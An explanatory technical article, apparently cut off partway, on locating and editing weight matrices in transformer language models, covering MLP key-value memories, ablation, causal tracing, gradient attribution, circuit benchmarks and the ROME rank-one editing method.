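# Locating and editing weight matrices to change how a language model behaves

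## The proposal and the parts of a language model it concerns

A large language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The model stores what it learned in training in its weights, which are numbers arranged in a few hundred large tables called weight matrices. Each matrix turns one vector (a list of numbers) inside the model into another. The weights stay the same whatever text the model processes, but the model computes new vectors, called activations, for each text.

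Model editing means changing chosen weights to alter one behaviour while leaving the rest alone. The proposal is to find the matrices on which a property depends, such as a stored fact, a grammatical ability or an unwanted behaviour, and change the numbers in them so that the model's behaviour changes without retraining. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 papers, presents this as a pipeline in which localisation identifies the parts of the model on which the behaviour depends and an intervention on those parts follows.

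Engineers want to edit weights partly because retraining a flawed model is expensive and can introduce new faults, as Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) point out in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, which argues for interpretability work that guides practical action. They hope editing will allow cheap bug fixes and policy updates after release, though they concede that it is not yet fully practical. In *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra edit 0.016% of the weights of Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small open model whose reasoning tended to run in loops. The model's score on MATH-500, a mathematics test, rose from 7.9% to 48.1%. A follow-up on small edits against the same fault, *A Bias in Disguise* (2026), cost about $49 in rented computing.

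Engineers also want a repair to fix the fault without changing anything else, and they want to know what they changed. An edit replaces a matrix $W$ with $W + \Delta$, where $\Delta$ is a matrix of changes whose entries are mostly zero. Anyone can count and inspect the non-zero entries, or subtract them to undo the edit. This is an advantage over a training run that shifts every weight slightly, although a list of changed weights does not by itself explain their effect.

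### Inside one layer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which are stacks of layers with the same design. *Scalpel and Brush* (Koltcov, Ignatenko and colleagues, 2026) edits Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct, a transformer with 28 layers and 1.54 billion weights.

For each token the model keeps a running vector of 1,536 numbers, the residual stream. It begins as that token's row in the embedding matrix, which has one row for every token in the vocabulary. Each layer then computes two corrections and adds them in turn, one from its attention heads and one from its MLP (multilayer perceptron):

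$$h' = h + \text{Attention}(h), \qquad h_{\text{next}} = h' + \text{MLP}(h').$$

These equations leave out a rescaling of the vector before each step. After the last layer, the model scores each token by comparing the stream with that token's embedding, then converts the scores into probabilities for the next token.

The residual stream is therefore the sum of the original embedding and the output of every layer so far. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) built their analysis in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* on this fact, and much localisation work relies on it, because a sum can be separated into the contributions of its terms. Because the outputs are added, a later layer can also cancel what an earlier one wrote, and Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some heads and neurons do this.

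Attention heads move information between tokens. A head has four matrices. Its query matrix $W_Q$ turns the current token's vector into a query, and its key matrix $W_K$ turns the vector of each token up to and including the current one into a key. The dot product of query and key, divided by a constant, gives each of those tokens a score, and a function called softmax turns the scores into fractions $A_{ij}$ that add up to one. The value matrix $W_V$ extracts a smaller vector from each token, the head averages these vectors using the fractions, and the output matrix $W_O$ converts the average into something the head can add to the stream:

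$$\text{head}(x)_i = W_O \sum_j A_{ij}\, W_V\, x_j .$$

Suppose that at the last word of "The Eiffel Tower stands in", a head gives "Tower" a fraction of 0.9. Most of what the head adds at "in" then comes from what earlier layers put in the vector for "Tower". The head computes these fractions with its query and key matrices, and uses its value and output matrices to compute what to add from each word's vector. The heads in a layer work independently, and the layer adds their outputs together.

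In the formula, the value and output matrices affect the result only through their product, $W_O W_V$. Multiplying $W_V$ by any invertible matrix and $W_O$ by its inverse would leave the model's behavior unchanged. So although we can ask what information the pair holds, there may be no answer to which of the two matrices holds the information a head moves.

The MLP processes each token separately. In Qwen2.5-Math, it has three matrices. The gate and up-projection matrices turn the 1,536 numbers of the stream into the activations of 8,960 hidden units, or neurons. The down-projection matrix turns those activations back into 1,536 numbers, which the MLP adds to the stream. Across the model's 28 layers, these matrices hold 75% of its weights.

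### The output of an MLP as a sum of columns

A miniature MLP shows what the down-projection matrix does. Let the residual stream have two numbers and the MLP two neurons, and use the older design with no gate, in which a neuron's activation is zero whenever its input is negative. Take the matrices

$$W_{\text{up}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & -0.5 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_{\text{down}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 \\ 3 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

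and the input $x = (1, 1)$. Each row of the up-projection matrix, multiplied into $x$, gives one neuron's activation: $1 + 1 = 2$ for neuron 1 and $1 - 0.5 = 0.5$ for neuron 2. The output is then

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 \\ 3 & 0 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 2 \\ 0.5 \end{pmatrix} = 2\begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 3 \end{pmatrix} + 0.5\begin{pmatrix} 2 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 3 \\ 6 \end{pmatrix}.$$

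Each neuron owns one column of the down-projection matrix, and its activation sets how much of that column goes into the stream. For a different input, $x' = (0.5, 1.5)$, neuron 1 again has activation 2, but neuron 2 receives $-0.25$ and stays at zero. Column 2 drops out and the output is $(2, 6)$. In a full-sized model with activations $a_i(x)$ and columns $d_i$, the same sum runs over thousands of neurons:

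$$\text{MLP}(x) = \sum_i a_i(x)\, d_i .$$

Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, gave this sum the interpretation on which much later editing work rests. Feed-forward layer is another name for an MLP. On their account each neuron is a small memory. Its row in the first matrix is a key that detects a pattern in the text, and its column in the down-projection matrix is a value that favours certain next words. (These keys and values are unrelated to the key and value matrices of attention.)

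They tested the idea on a 16-layer language model trained on Wikipedia text, with 4,096 neurons per layer. For each of 160 randomly chosen keys, they collected the 25 text openings that activated it most strongly and asked graduate students to look for patterns. The students found at least one pattern for every key. Keys in the lower layers mostly responded to surface features, such as a particular last word, while keys in the upper layers more often responded to topics, such as television shows. One value in layer 15 favoured the word "part", which was the next word in 92% of the 50 text openings that activated its key most.

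Such pairs are rare. In the upper layers, a value's top-ranked word matched the word that followed its key's strongest trigger in at most about 3.5% of cases. That is far above chance (0.0004%), but in the lower ten layers the figure was close to zero. Memories also act in combination. A typical input activated between 10% and 50% of the memories in a layer, and in at least 68% of cases the top-ranked word of the layer's total output was not the top-ranked word of any single memory in it. The picture of a memory bank describes the arithmetic accurately, but it gives much weaker support to the idea that an engineer can find a single fact in a single column.

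Researchers have nonetheless kept using this interpretation. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) starts from the same weighted sum and compares these memories with sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that researchers train to represent activations as a longer list of mostly inactive features.

### Which unit a claim is about

Researchers make claims of responsibility about units of very different sizes. In Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B they compare as follows.

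| Unit | Number in the model | Weights in each |
|---|---|---|
| Layer | 28 | about 47 million |
| Matrix | 196 in the layers, plus the embedding matrix | 0.4 to 14 million within the layers |
| Attention head | 336 | about 0.4 million, plus key and value matrices in common with five other heads |
| Neuron | 250,880 | 4,608 |
| Single weight | 1.54 billion | 1 |
| Direction across many weights | no fixed number | up to all of them |

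A claim can be true of a layer but of none of its individual neurons if many neurons each contribute a little. A single neuron may also respond to several unrelated concepts, so editing its column affects all of them. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to superposition, in which networks represent more features than they have neurons.

Single weights are even harder to interpret. Elhage and colleagues note that rotating the whole residual stream, along with every matrix that reads from or writes to it, would leave the model's behaviour unchanged. So the 700th number in the stream, for example, has no meaning of its own, and neither does the single weight connecting a neuron to it. This problem doesn't apply to a neuron's whole column of weights, because the column still points the same way relative to everything else in the stream after the rotation.

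A direction across many weights is a set of small changes, made together in fixed proportions, that may involve every matrix in the model. *Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic* describes one way to find such a direction. The method briefly trains one copy of a model towards a behaviour and another copy towards its opposite, then subtracts one set of weight changes from the other. Adding a multiple of the difference to the original weights modified traits such as sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. If a property is encoded in a direction like this, it can't be located in a single matrix.

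### Editing, steering and fine-tuning

The literature does not always distinguish weight editing from steering. Zhang and colleagues, for instance, use "steering" for both permanent changes to weights and temporary changes to activations. In the narrower and more common sense, steering changes only the activations. While the model runs, software adds a steering vector $v$ to the residual stream, $h \to h + \alpha v$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength. The weights stay the same, so the model returns to its original behaviour when the software stops adding the vector.

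Fine-tuning changes the weights through further training. The engineer supplies examples and a measure of error, and gradient descent, the standard training procedure, computes the new weights. LoRA, a version that uses fewer computing resources, requires the change to each matrix to be a product of two thin matrices. An editor, by contrast, decides where to make the change based on a finding about the model. The two approaches overlap in practice, since some methods first locate a few matrices and then run gradient descent only on those.

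The column view shows how close editing and steering can be. Add a vector $\delta$ to column $i$ of the down-projection matrix, and the output of the MLP becomes

$$\text{MLP}(x) + a_i(x)\,\delta .$$

Koltcov and colleagues describe this as a conditional steering vector, since the model adds $\delta$ only where neuron $i$ is active, and in proportion to its activation. It is also the simplest rank-one edit, meaning a change that adds the product of one column vector and one row vector to a weight matrix. Researchers have used rank-one edits to rewrite individual facts in language models.

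The distinction between weights and activations also matters when interpreting evidence. Most localisation experiments intervene on activations, one text at a time. If an activation in layer 10 carries the answer to a question, the matrices that put it there may be in layers 3 to 9. However, holding a neuron at zero on every text has exactly the same effect as a change to the weights, namely setting the neuron's down-projection column to zero.

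### Four meanings of "responsible"

Someone who says that a matrix is responsible for a property may mean that the model loses the property without it (necessity), that the matrix is enough to produce the property (sufficiency), that changing the matrix changes the property (editability), or that such a change alters little else (specificity). Even in the miniature MLP above, some of these claims can be true while others are false. Suppose the second number of the output controls how formal the text sounds, and the first controls something unrelated.

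| Change to $W_{\text{down}}$ | Output for $x$ | Output for $x'$ |
|---|---|---|
| None | (3, 6) | (2, 6) |
| Column 1 set to zero | (1, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Column 2 set to zero | (2, 6) | (2, 6) |
| Column 2 changed to (2, −12) | (3, 0) | (2, 6) |
| Column 1 changed to (1, 0) | (3, 0) | (2, 0) |

Formality vanishes when column 1 is removed and survives when only column 1 remains, so column 1 is both necessary and sufficient for formality. Column 2 contributes nothing to formality, but an engineer can still remove formality for $x$ by rewriting column 2 so that neuron 2 cancels what neuron 1 adds. A successful edit therefore does not show that the property was located where the edit was made. This edit also fails for $x'$, where neuron 2 is inactive. Setting column 1 to zero removes formality for both inputs but damages the unrelated first number. Only the change in the last row is both effective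 and specific.

It is easy to show that a weight matrix is necessary for a behavior, but this is weak evidence of a specific role unless someone also checks what else the model loses without that matrix. Zeroing out the embedding matrix, for example, destroys a model's grammar along with everything else it can do.

Tests of necessity and sufficiency can also identify different parts of the same mechanism. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024), a guide to experiments that copy activations from one run of a model into another, illustrates this with a circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head carries "Nobel" forward, and a neuron in the next layer combines it with "Peace" to produce the answer. Corrupting the head's output, the neuron's output or the embeddings of the two words removes the answer, so all three are necessary. But restoring them one at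 a time in a corrupted run brings "Prize" back only when the neuron's output is restored, so only that output is sufficient.

Redundancy produces the opposite mismatch. Suppose three components each add 2 to an answer's score, and the model gives that answer whenever the total exceeds 1. Any one component is enough to produce the answer, but switching off any one still leaves a total of 4, so a researcher who switches them off one at a time will conclude that none of them matters. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves, for an idealised model, that the two kinds of test depend on different quantities and that neither result sets a limit on the other.

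In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) examined 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers and judged that about half could be read as stronger than their evidence. They attributed this to unsettled terminology, not unreliable experiments. In a typical case, researchers restore a behaviour by intervening on a component and then call that component "the" mechanism. On the paper's analysis, the experiment has found a way to control the behaviour, and there may be others.

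## How researchers find the weights behind a behaviour

Researchers find the weights behind a behaviour by scoring each part of the model and selecting the highest-scoring parts. Zhang and colleagues sort the methods into six groups by what the score measures.

| Group | What the researcher computes for each part | What the method requires |
|---|---|---|
| Magnitude analysis | The size of its weights or activations | Example texts, for activations |
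| Causal attribution | The change in the output when something else replaces it | At least one run of the model per part |
| Gradient detection | How sensitive the output is to small changes in it | A few runs, with gradients |
| Probing | How well a small classifier can read a property from its activations | Labelled texts and some training |
| Vocabulary projection | The words it favours | The matrix that scores output words |
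| Circuit discovery | Whether its connections belong to a small network that preserves the behaviour | Many runs, or gradient estimates |

Magnitude analysis and probing give the weakest evidence. A neuron can be very active on texts about France without affecting any answer, and a classifier can extract a fact from an activation even if no later layer uses it. Researchers therefore usually follow either method with a causal test.

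### Ablation

An ablation experiment needs a set of prompts and a measure of the behaviour, such as the probability of the correct answer. The researcher runs the model normally, runs it again with one part's output overwritten, and records how much the measure changes. The result depends heavily on what replaces the output.

Zero ablation sets an activation to zero, which is rarely a neutral value. Suppose a neuron's activation is 5.2 on texts about France and 4.8 on everything else. During training, the later layers adapted to a stream in which this neuron always contributes about 5 times its column. Setting the activation to zero removes the difference of 0.4, which carries the information about France, but it also removes the constant contribution. The later layers then receive a stream unlike any in training, and the model may fail for reasons unrelated to France.

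Mean ablation replaces a component's activation with its average over a dataset, which removes the variation but keeps the constant part. But the average can be a value the component never normally takes. For example, if a neuron's activation is 0 half the time and 10 the other half, mean ablation sets it to 5.

Resample ablation replaces a part's activation with the one from a run on a different text, so the part only takes values that the model actually produces. The choice of text determines what the experiment tests. *How to use and interpret activation patching* gives the example of "The Colosseum is in". Copying activations from an Italian version of the sentence reveals the parts that track the language, while copying from "The Louvre is in" reveals the parts that track the landmark. A part that does the same job for both landmarks, such as signalling that the answer is a place, shows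 no effect in the second experiment, even if the model's answer depends on it.

All three kinds of ablation can underestimate a part's contribution when other parts compensate for its loss. The guide describes backup heads, which become active only when another head fails. In one study it cites, backup heads compensated for about 70% of the lost contribution, so the ablation showed only about 30% of what the original head normally adds.

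### Causal tracing

Researchers use ablation to look for parts of a model whose removal breaks an answer, and causal tracing to look for activations that restore the answer after they have damaged the input. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) used causal tracing to look for stored facts. The method takes three runs, shown here on the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of".

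1. In the clean run, the model processes the prompt normally and the researcher saves every activation. The probability of "Seattle" is 0.923.
2. In the corrupted run, the researcher adds random noise to the embeddings of the tokens in "The Space Needle". The probability of "Seattle" falls to 0.001.
3. In the restored run, the researcher adds the noise again but overwrites the activation at one token and layer with its saved clean value. The model computes everything after that point as usual.

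The probabilities come from Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, who write the tracing effect of the activation $v$ at token $t$ and layer $\ell$ as

$$\text{effect}(t,\ell) = p(\text{Seattle} \mid \text{noise},\ v_{t,\ell}\ \text{restored}) - p(\text{Seattle} \mid \text{noise}).$$

For example, if restoring one activation raised the probability to 0.462, its effect would be 0.461, half of the 0.922 that the noise removed. Repeating the third run for every token and layer produces a grid of effects.

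Meng and colleagues averaged such grids over 1,000 facts known to GPT-2 XL, a model with 48 layers. Noise lowered the average probability of the correct answer from 27.0% to 8.5%. Restoring the residual stream at layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 percentage points on average. Activations in the last layers at the end of the prompt also had large effects, as expected, since the model produces its answer there. The peak at the subject's name was a new finding. Some facts differed from the average pattern. For "Mitsubishi Electric", for example, the decisive token was in "Mitsubishi".

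The researchers then restored only the output of a single MLP, which had almost no effect. They concluded that the information builds up over several layers, so they restored ten neighbouring MLPs at a time. The effect at the subject's last token then peaked at 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention outputs.

Restoring a window of layers together can have a far larger effect than the sum of the effects of restoring each layer alone, because probabilities do not add up the way scores do. Suppose each of ten MLPs adds 1 to the score of "Seattle" and leaves other words alone. Restoring one of them raises the word's probability from 0.001 to 0.003, while restoring all ten raises it to 0.96. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, confirmed that restoring windows produces sharper peaks than restoring single layers and adding up their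 effects. They recommend measuring differences between scores, which also reveal parts of the model that work against the answer. With a ten-layer window, a peak "at layer 17" is the effect of restoring layers 13 to 22 together, so it cannot single out one matrix.

The results also depend on the kind of damage. Zhang and Nanda repeated the experiment on GPT-2 XL, but instead of adding noise they replaced the subject with a similar one, such as "The Colosseum" for "The Eiffel Tower". The clear peak around layer 16 almost disappeared. Across window sizes, noise gave peaks two to five times as high. Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise, like zero ablation, puts the model into states it does not normally enter. On another task, an attention head that helps with ordinary prompts appeared harmful under noise, and its usual attention pattern had largely disappeared. They do not call the noise results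 illusory, and on some arithmetic prompts swapping tokens gave the sharper peaks. Meng and colleagues had found similar patterns with several other kinds of noise, but that check could not reveal a problem common to all noise.

Even a clear tracing result is only indirect evidence about a weight matrix, because all three runs use the same weights. Restoring an MLP's clean output helps equally whether that MLP's own weights linked the Space Needle to Seattle or an earlier layer made the link and the MLP passed it on.

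In a further experiment, Meng and colleagues restored the residual stream at one layer while keeping that token's MLP outputs at their corrupted values. Restoring the lowest layers no longer had an effect, but restoring higher layers still did. So MLPs in between are essential to recall, although the experiment does not show which of their matrices holds the fact. Tracing also does not identify the best place for an edit. Hase and colleagues found that a layer's tracing effect for a fact was almost unrelated to how well editing the fact at that layer worked.

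### Gradient attribution

Testing parts one at a time is slow when a model has hundreds of thousands of neurons. A gradient is a cheaper guide. After a single run, the procedure used in training can work backwards through the model and compute, for every activation at once, how fast the output would change if that activation changed slightly. Multiplying this rate by the change that an ablation would make gives an estimate of the ablation's effect:

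$$\Delta F \approx \frac{\partial F}{\partial o}\,\Delta o .$$

Here $F$ is the output and $o$ the activation. Zhang and colleagues recommend such estimates for a first ranking, before slower causal tests.

The estimate fails when the output does not change at a steady rate. Suppose the probability of an answer rises from 0.1 to 0.9 as a neuron's activation goes from 0 to 1, and stays at 0.9 beyond that. If the neuron's activation is 2, the gradient there is zero and the neuron appears irrelevant. Integrated gradients avoid this by averaging the gradient over the whole path from zero to the actual value. Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, score neuron $i$, with normal activation $\bar w_i$, as

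$$\text{Attr}(w_i) = \bar w_i \int_0^1 \frac{\partial P(\alpha \bar w_i)}{\partial w_i}\, d\alpha ,$$

where $P$ is the probability of the correct answer. They approximate the integral with 20 steps. In the example, the gradient is 0.8 over the first half of the path and zero over the second, so it averages 0.4, and the score is $2 \times 0.4 = 0.8$. That is exactly the drop in probability from setting the neuron to zero. The same holds for any smooth $P$ when only one neuron varies, since the integral equals $P(\bar w_i) - P(0)$. The score therefore inherits the weakness of zero ablation.

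Dai and colleagues applied it to BERT, a 12-layer model that fills in blanks, such as the one in "The capital of Ireland is ___". They used 27,738 facts, each phrased in about nine ways on average. For each prompt, they kept the neurons that scored more than 0.2 times the highest score. They then kept only the neurons that passed for more than 70% of a fact's prompts, because they expected neurons for grammar or wording to vary between phrasings. For each type of fact, they adjusted the 70% threshold in steps of five percentage points until an average of two to five neurons per fact remained.

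The procedure selected an average of 4.13 "knowledge neurons" per fact, but the researchers had adjusted the threshold to get a number of that size, so it doesn't show that BERT stores a fact in four neurons. Changing the neurons' activations gives better evidence of their role. Setting a fact's neurons to zero lowered the probability of the right answer by 29% on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31%. Doing the same to neurons chosen only for being highly active changed it by less than 2% either way. On texts from the web, the knowledge neurons were also far more active when the text mentioned both halves of a fact (0.485 on average) than when it mentioned only the first (0.019). Still, the right answer kept about 71% of its original probability with these neurons at zero, so much of what supports it must lie elsewhere.

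Most of these neurons were in BERT's top layers, whereas tracing pointed to the middle layers of GPT-2 XL. The models differ, and Dai and colleagues scored neurons only at the blank, so they could not have found a step at the subject's name. But Meng and colleagues also computed integrated gradients for examples they had already traced, and the resulting maps were scattered and highlighted neither the subject's last token nor the middle MLPs. The two methods can therefore give different results for the same model and prompts.

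### Learning which weights to keep

Researchers can narrow the search to individual weights by training a mask, which assigns each weight a number between 0 and 1. In *Understanding Language Model Circuits through Knowledge Editing*, Ge, Rudzicz and Zhu (2024) trained a mask on GPT-2 to keep the model's answers on a task while switching off as many weights as possible. They call the remaining subnetwork a circuit. With 5% of its weights left, the model scored between 84% and 97% on five classification tasks.

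This shows that the surviving weights are sufficient for the task, but not that the full model relies on them, because training can search an enormous number of combinations and may assemble one that works by itself. The circuits were also not very specific. Circuits for different tasks shared 13% to 18% of their weights, against 5% by chance. The researchers used a test of agreement between nouns and determiners (words such as "this" and "these") to find a circuit containing half the weights. That circuit also gave higher probabilities to facts such as "a cat is a kind of animal" than the other half of the model did.

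### Reading the weights without running text

All the methods described so far depend on the prompts that researchers choose. Static methods use only the model's weights, so they cannot miss something because no prompt triggered it.

Vocabulary projection treats a column of the down-projection matrix as if it were the final residual stream and takes its dot product with every word's embedding, which gives a ranked list of words for each neuron. For example, if the embedding of "tea" is $(1, 0)$ and that of "king" is $(0, 1)$, the column $(1, 3)$ from the miniature MLP has dot products of 1 and 3 with them, so "king" ranks higher. The list is most reliable near the top of the model, where little processing remains. A vector written in layer 3 may serve mainly as input to layer 4, in which case its top-ranked words mean little.

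In *Can We Statically Locate Knowledge in Large Language Models?*, Armengol-Estapé, Li and colleagues (2024) started from the embedding of a word, such as "CEO", and looked for the rows of the MLPs' first matrices that pointed in the most similar direction. They then set those rows to zero and asked the model to name the chief executives of large companies. In OPT-6.7B, zeroing the closest 2% of rows cut accuracy to 7%, while zeroing the same number of random rows left it at 87%. Accuracy on national capitals, the control, stayed at 100%. The effect was less specific in GPT-NeoX-20B, where accuracy on capitals fell to 71%.

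A search that never runs the model can evidently find weights that matter for a topic, but what those weights do is less clear. The rows nearest to "CEO" may help the model identify questions about CEOs without storing any of the names. Removing such rows would cause the same failures as removing rows that did store the names.

Singular value decomposition (SVD) splits a whole matrix into simple pieces by algebra alone:

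$$W = \sum_k \sigma_k\, u_k v_k^{\top}.$$

Each piece reads one direction of the input, $v_k$, and writes one direction of the output, $u_k$, with strength $\sigma_k$. The read directions are all perpendicular to one another, and so are the write directions. For example,

$$\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix} = 3 \cdot \frac12\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix} + 1 \cdot \frac12\begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

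The stronger piece responds to the sum of the two input numbers and the weaker one to their difference, which is hard to see from the matrix's four original entries. *SVD as a Fast Interpretability Method for Transformers* (2026) treats each piece of an MLP matrix as a detector joined to an effect, and measures how much each piece contributes to a prediction. In GPT-2 models, this method identified the dominant pathways with a tiny fraction of the computation needed by methods that train additional networks. *Beyond Components* (2025) applies the same decomposition to attention heads and MLPs, and finds several independent computations within a single head or MLP.

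SVD ranks pieces by how strongly they amplify their input, but a piece's strength doesn't always reflect its importance. *Small Singular Values Matter* (2025) compared the strengths of pieces in trained models with those expected of random matrices, and found that the weakest pieces differed as well as the strongest. A researcher who examines only the strongest pieces will therefore miss some of what the model learned. The choice of pieces can also be arbitrary. When two have equal strength, as in a matrix that doubles its input, any pair of perpendicular directions would work equally well. A concept also doesn't have to correspond to a single piece. Parameter decomposition, a newer family of methods, instead learns the pieces from the model's behaviour.

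### How well the methods recover known mechanisms

These methods are hard to compare because researchers rarely know which parts of a real model produce a given behaviour. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) provides a benchmark for comparing them on four tasks, including arithmetic, science questions and completing sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", where the correct next word is "Mary".

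One test measures how well a circuit reproduces the full model's behaviour. Here a circuit is a set of attention heads and MLPs with the connections between them. The researchers replace everything outside the circuit with activations from a contrasting prompt, then compute its faithfulness:

$$f = \frac{m(\text{circuit}) - m(\text{empty})}{m(\text{full model}) - m(\text{empty})}.$$

The quantity $m$ is the gap between the scores of the two prompts' answers, and "empty" means that the researchers have replaced every part. A faithfulness of 1 means that the right answer leads by as much in the circuit as in the full model. The benchmark averages the distance of faithfulness from 1 over circuits of many sizes, from 0.1% of the connections upwards, so that the result doesn't depend on one cut-off.

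The other test uses a model that the researchers trained to contain a known circuit for the "Mary and John" task. The score is the chance that a method ranks a connection inside the circuit above one outside it, so guessing gives about 0.5.

| Method of scoring connections | Recovery of the known circuit (1 is perfect) | Distance from GPT-2's behaviour (0 is perfect) |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients, varying activations | 0.81 | 0.03 |
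| Plain gradients, mean replacement | 0.78 | 0.29 |
| Learned mask | 0.74 | 0.03 |
| Integrated gradients, varying the input | 0.71 | 0.03 |
| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 |
| Replacing each connection in turn | 0.28 | 0.02 |

The most surprising result is in the last row, where replacing each connection in turn gave the circuit closest to GPT-2's behaviour but recovered the known circuit less well than random scores did. This method measures directly what the gradient methods only estimate. Mueller and colleagues point out that it was so slow that they had to use fewer examples, and that the effects of removing connections singly may not predict the effect of removing many together. Plain gradients with mean replacement recovered the known circuit well but matched GPT-2's behaviour poorly. So a circuit that behaves like the model may still misrepresent its mechanism, although this evidence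 comes from a single artificial model.

The benchmark also compared types of ablation. Circuits found by replacing activations with those from contrasting prompts scored higher than circuits found using averages or "optimal" constants, which an optimiser chooses to do the least damage. The comparison somewhat favours contrasting prompts, since the benchmark grades circuits with the same kind of replacement.

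A separate track tests whether a method can find one intermediate variable inside an activation. In 17 + 25, the variable might be the 1 that a person would carry. If researchers have located it, they can replace it with its value from 30 + 47, where nothing carries, and the model should answer 32 instead of 42. This replacement worked in at most 65% of cases in Llama-3.1 8B and 44% in Gemma-2 2B. The best methods succeeded in 99% to 100% of cases when the variable was the letter of the answer to a multiple-choice science question. Features from sparse autoencoders were no better at locating variables than the plain numbers in the activation.

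*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a later competition on the same benchmark. One team improved the circuits by combining several scoring methods. Another team found that a connection could appear helpful in one sample of prompts and harmful in another from the same task, and improved accuracy by discarding such connections. Methods that worked on one model did not always work on another. A method that scores whole paths through the network came within 0.02 of GPT-2's behaviour on the "Mary and John" task, but missed Qwen-2.5 0.5B's by 0.57.

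Even two versions of one method may identify different parts. On the same task, Zhang and Nanda looked for 13 attention heads that earlier work had identified in GPT-2. Using probability as the measure, they found six when they added noise and six when they swapped names, but the two sets differed. All of these results concern one task at a time. As *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable* (2026) notes, a component can have different functions on different inputs, so an editor cannot learn from one task's circuit what else its weights do.

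## Rewriting a fact by changing one matrix

Meng and colleagues used causal tracing to single out the middle-layer MLPs of GPT-2 XL. They then developed Rank-One Model Editing (ROME) to test whether the weights there store facts. ROME rewrites a fact by changing a single down-projection matrix. It treats a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as "the Space Needle", "is in the city of" and "Seattle". The edit keeps the subject and relation but replaces the object, for example with "Paris".

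The method treats all the neuron activations at a token together as one key, and the MLP's output as the value stored under that key. This differs from the view that each neuron is a separate memory. The down-projection matrix $W$ turns keys into values. To rewrite a fact, an editor needs a new matrix $W'$ that turns one key $k$ into a new value $v$ and changes the values of all other keys as little as possible.

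### How ROME computes an edit

1. Choose a layer. For GPT-2 XL, the researchers chose layer 18, near the centre of the peak that tracing had found for MLPs.
2. Compute the key. They run the model on short texts that end with the subject's name, each with a different random opening, and record the layer's neuron activations at the last token of the name. The average is $k$. Without the random openings, the method's overall score on their main benchmark fell from 89.2 to 86.1.
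3. Find the value. Gradient descent searches for a vector $z$ that makes the model predict "Paris" when it replaces the MLP's output at that token. No weights change during this search.
4. Solve for the new matrix, using the formula derived below.

In the third step, the search minimises a sum of two terms. Leaving out a weighting factor and the average over random openings, it is

$$-\log P_z(\text{Paris} \mid \text{prompt}) + D_{\text{KL}}\big(P_z(\cdot \mid p') \,\|\, P(\cdot \mid p')\big), \qquad p' = \text{"The Space Needle is a"}.$$

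The first term falls as "Paris" becomes more probable. The second measures how far the model's continuations of "The Space Needle is a" have moved from the original ones, so it penalizes a $z$ that changes how the model describes the Space Needle. The best vector found in at most 20 steps becomes $v$.

The fourth step is a classical least-squares problem. Let the columns of $K$ be the keys that the layer already handles and the columns of $V$ their values. Meng and colleagues assume that training left $W$ at the best fit between them, which means $WKK^{\top} = VK^{\top}$. They then look for the matrix that fits the old pairs best while mapping the new key exactly:

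$$\text{minimise } \lVert W'K - V \rVert^2 \quad \text{such that} \quad W'k = v.$$

A Lagrange multiplier for each output number, collected in a vector $\Lambda$, turns this into $W'KK^{\top} = VK^{\top} + \Lambda k^{\top}$. Subtracting the equation for $W$ and writing $C = KK^{\top}$ leaves $(W' - W)C = \Lambda k^{\top}$, so

$$W' = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k)^{\top}, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v - Wk}{(C^{-1}k)^{\top}k}.$$

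Requiring $W'k = v$ gives the expression for $\Lambda$. The change is a rank-one edit, which gives the method its name. It usually alters every entry of the matrix, but a column vector and a row vector describe it completely, so an engineer can store those two vectors and subtract the edit later.

The formula needs only $C$, not a full list of the keys in $K$, which nobody has. $C$ measures how strongly each pair of neurons tends to be active together. It is called a covariance matrix, although their average activations are not subtracted. Meng and colleagues estimated it from the activations at 100,000 tokens of Wikipedia text. Each edit took about two seconds on one graphics processor.

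### What the covariance matrix protects

The formula also gives the effect of the edit on any other key $x$:

$$W'x = Wx + g(x)\,(v - Wk), \qquad g(x) = \frac{k^{\top}C^{-1}x}{k^{\top}C^{-1}k}.$$

For the edited subject, $g = 1$ and the output changes by the full amount. For any other input $x$, $g(x)$ is the fraction of that change that is added to the output.

Take a matrix with two inputs and two outputs, let $W$ and $C$ both be the identity, and choose $k = (1, 0)$ and $v = (0, 2)$. Then $\Lambda = (0,2) - (1,0) = (-1, 2)$ and

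$$W' = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} -1 \\ 2 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 2 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

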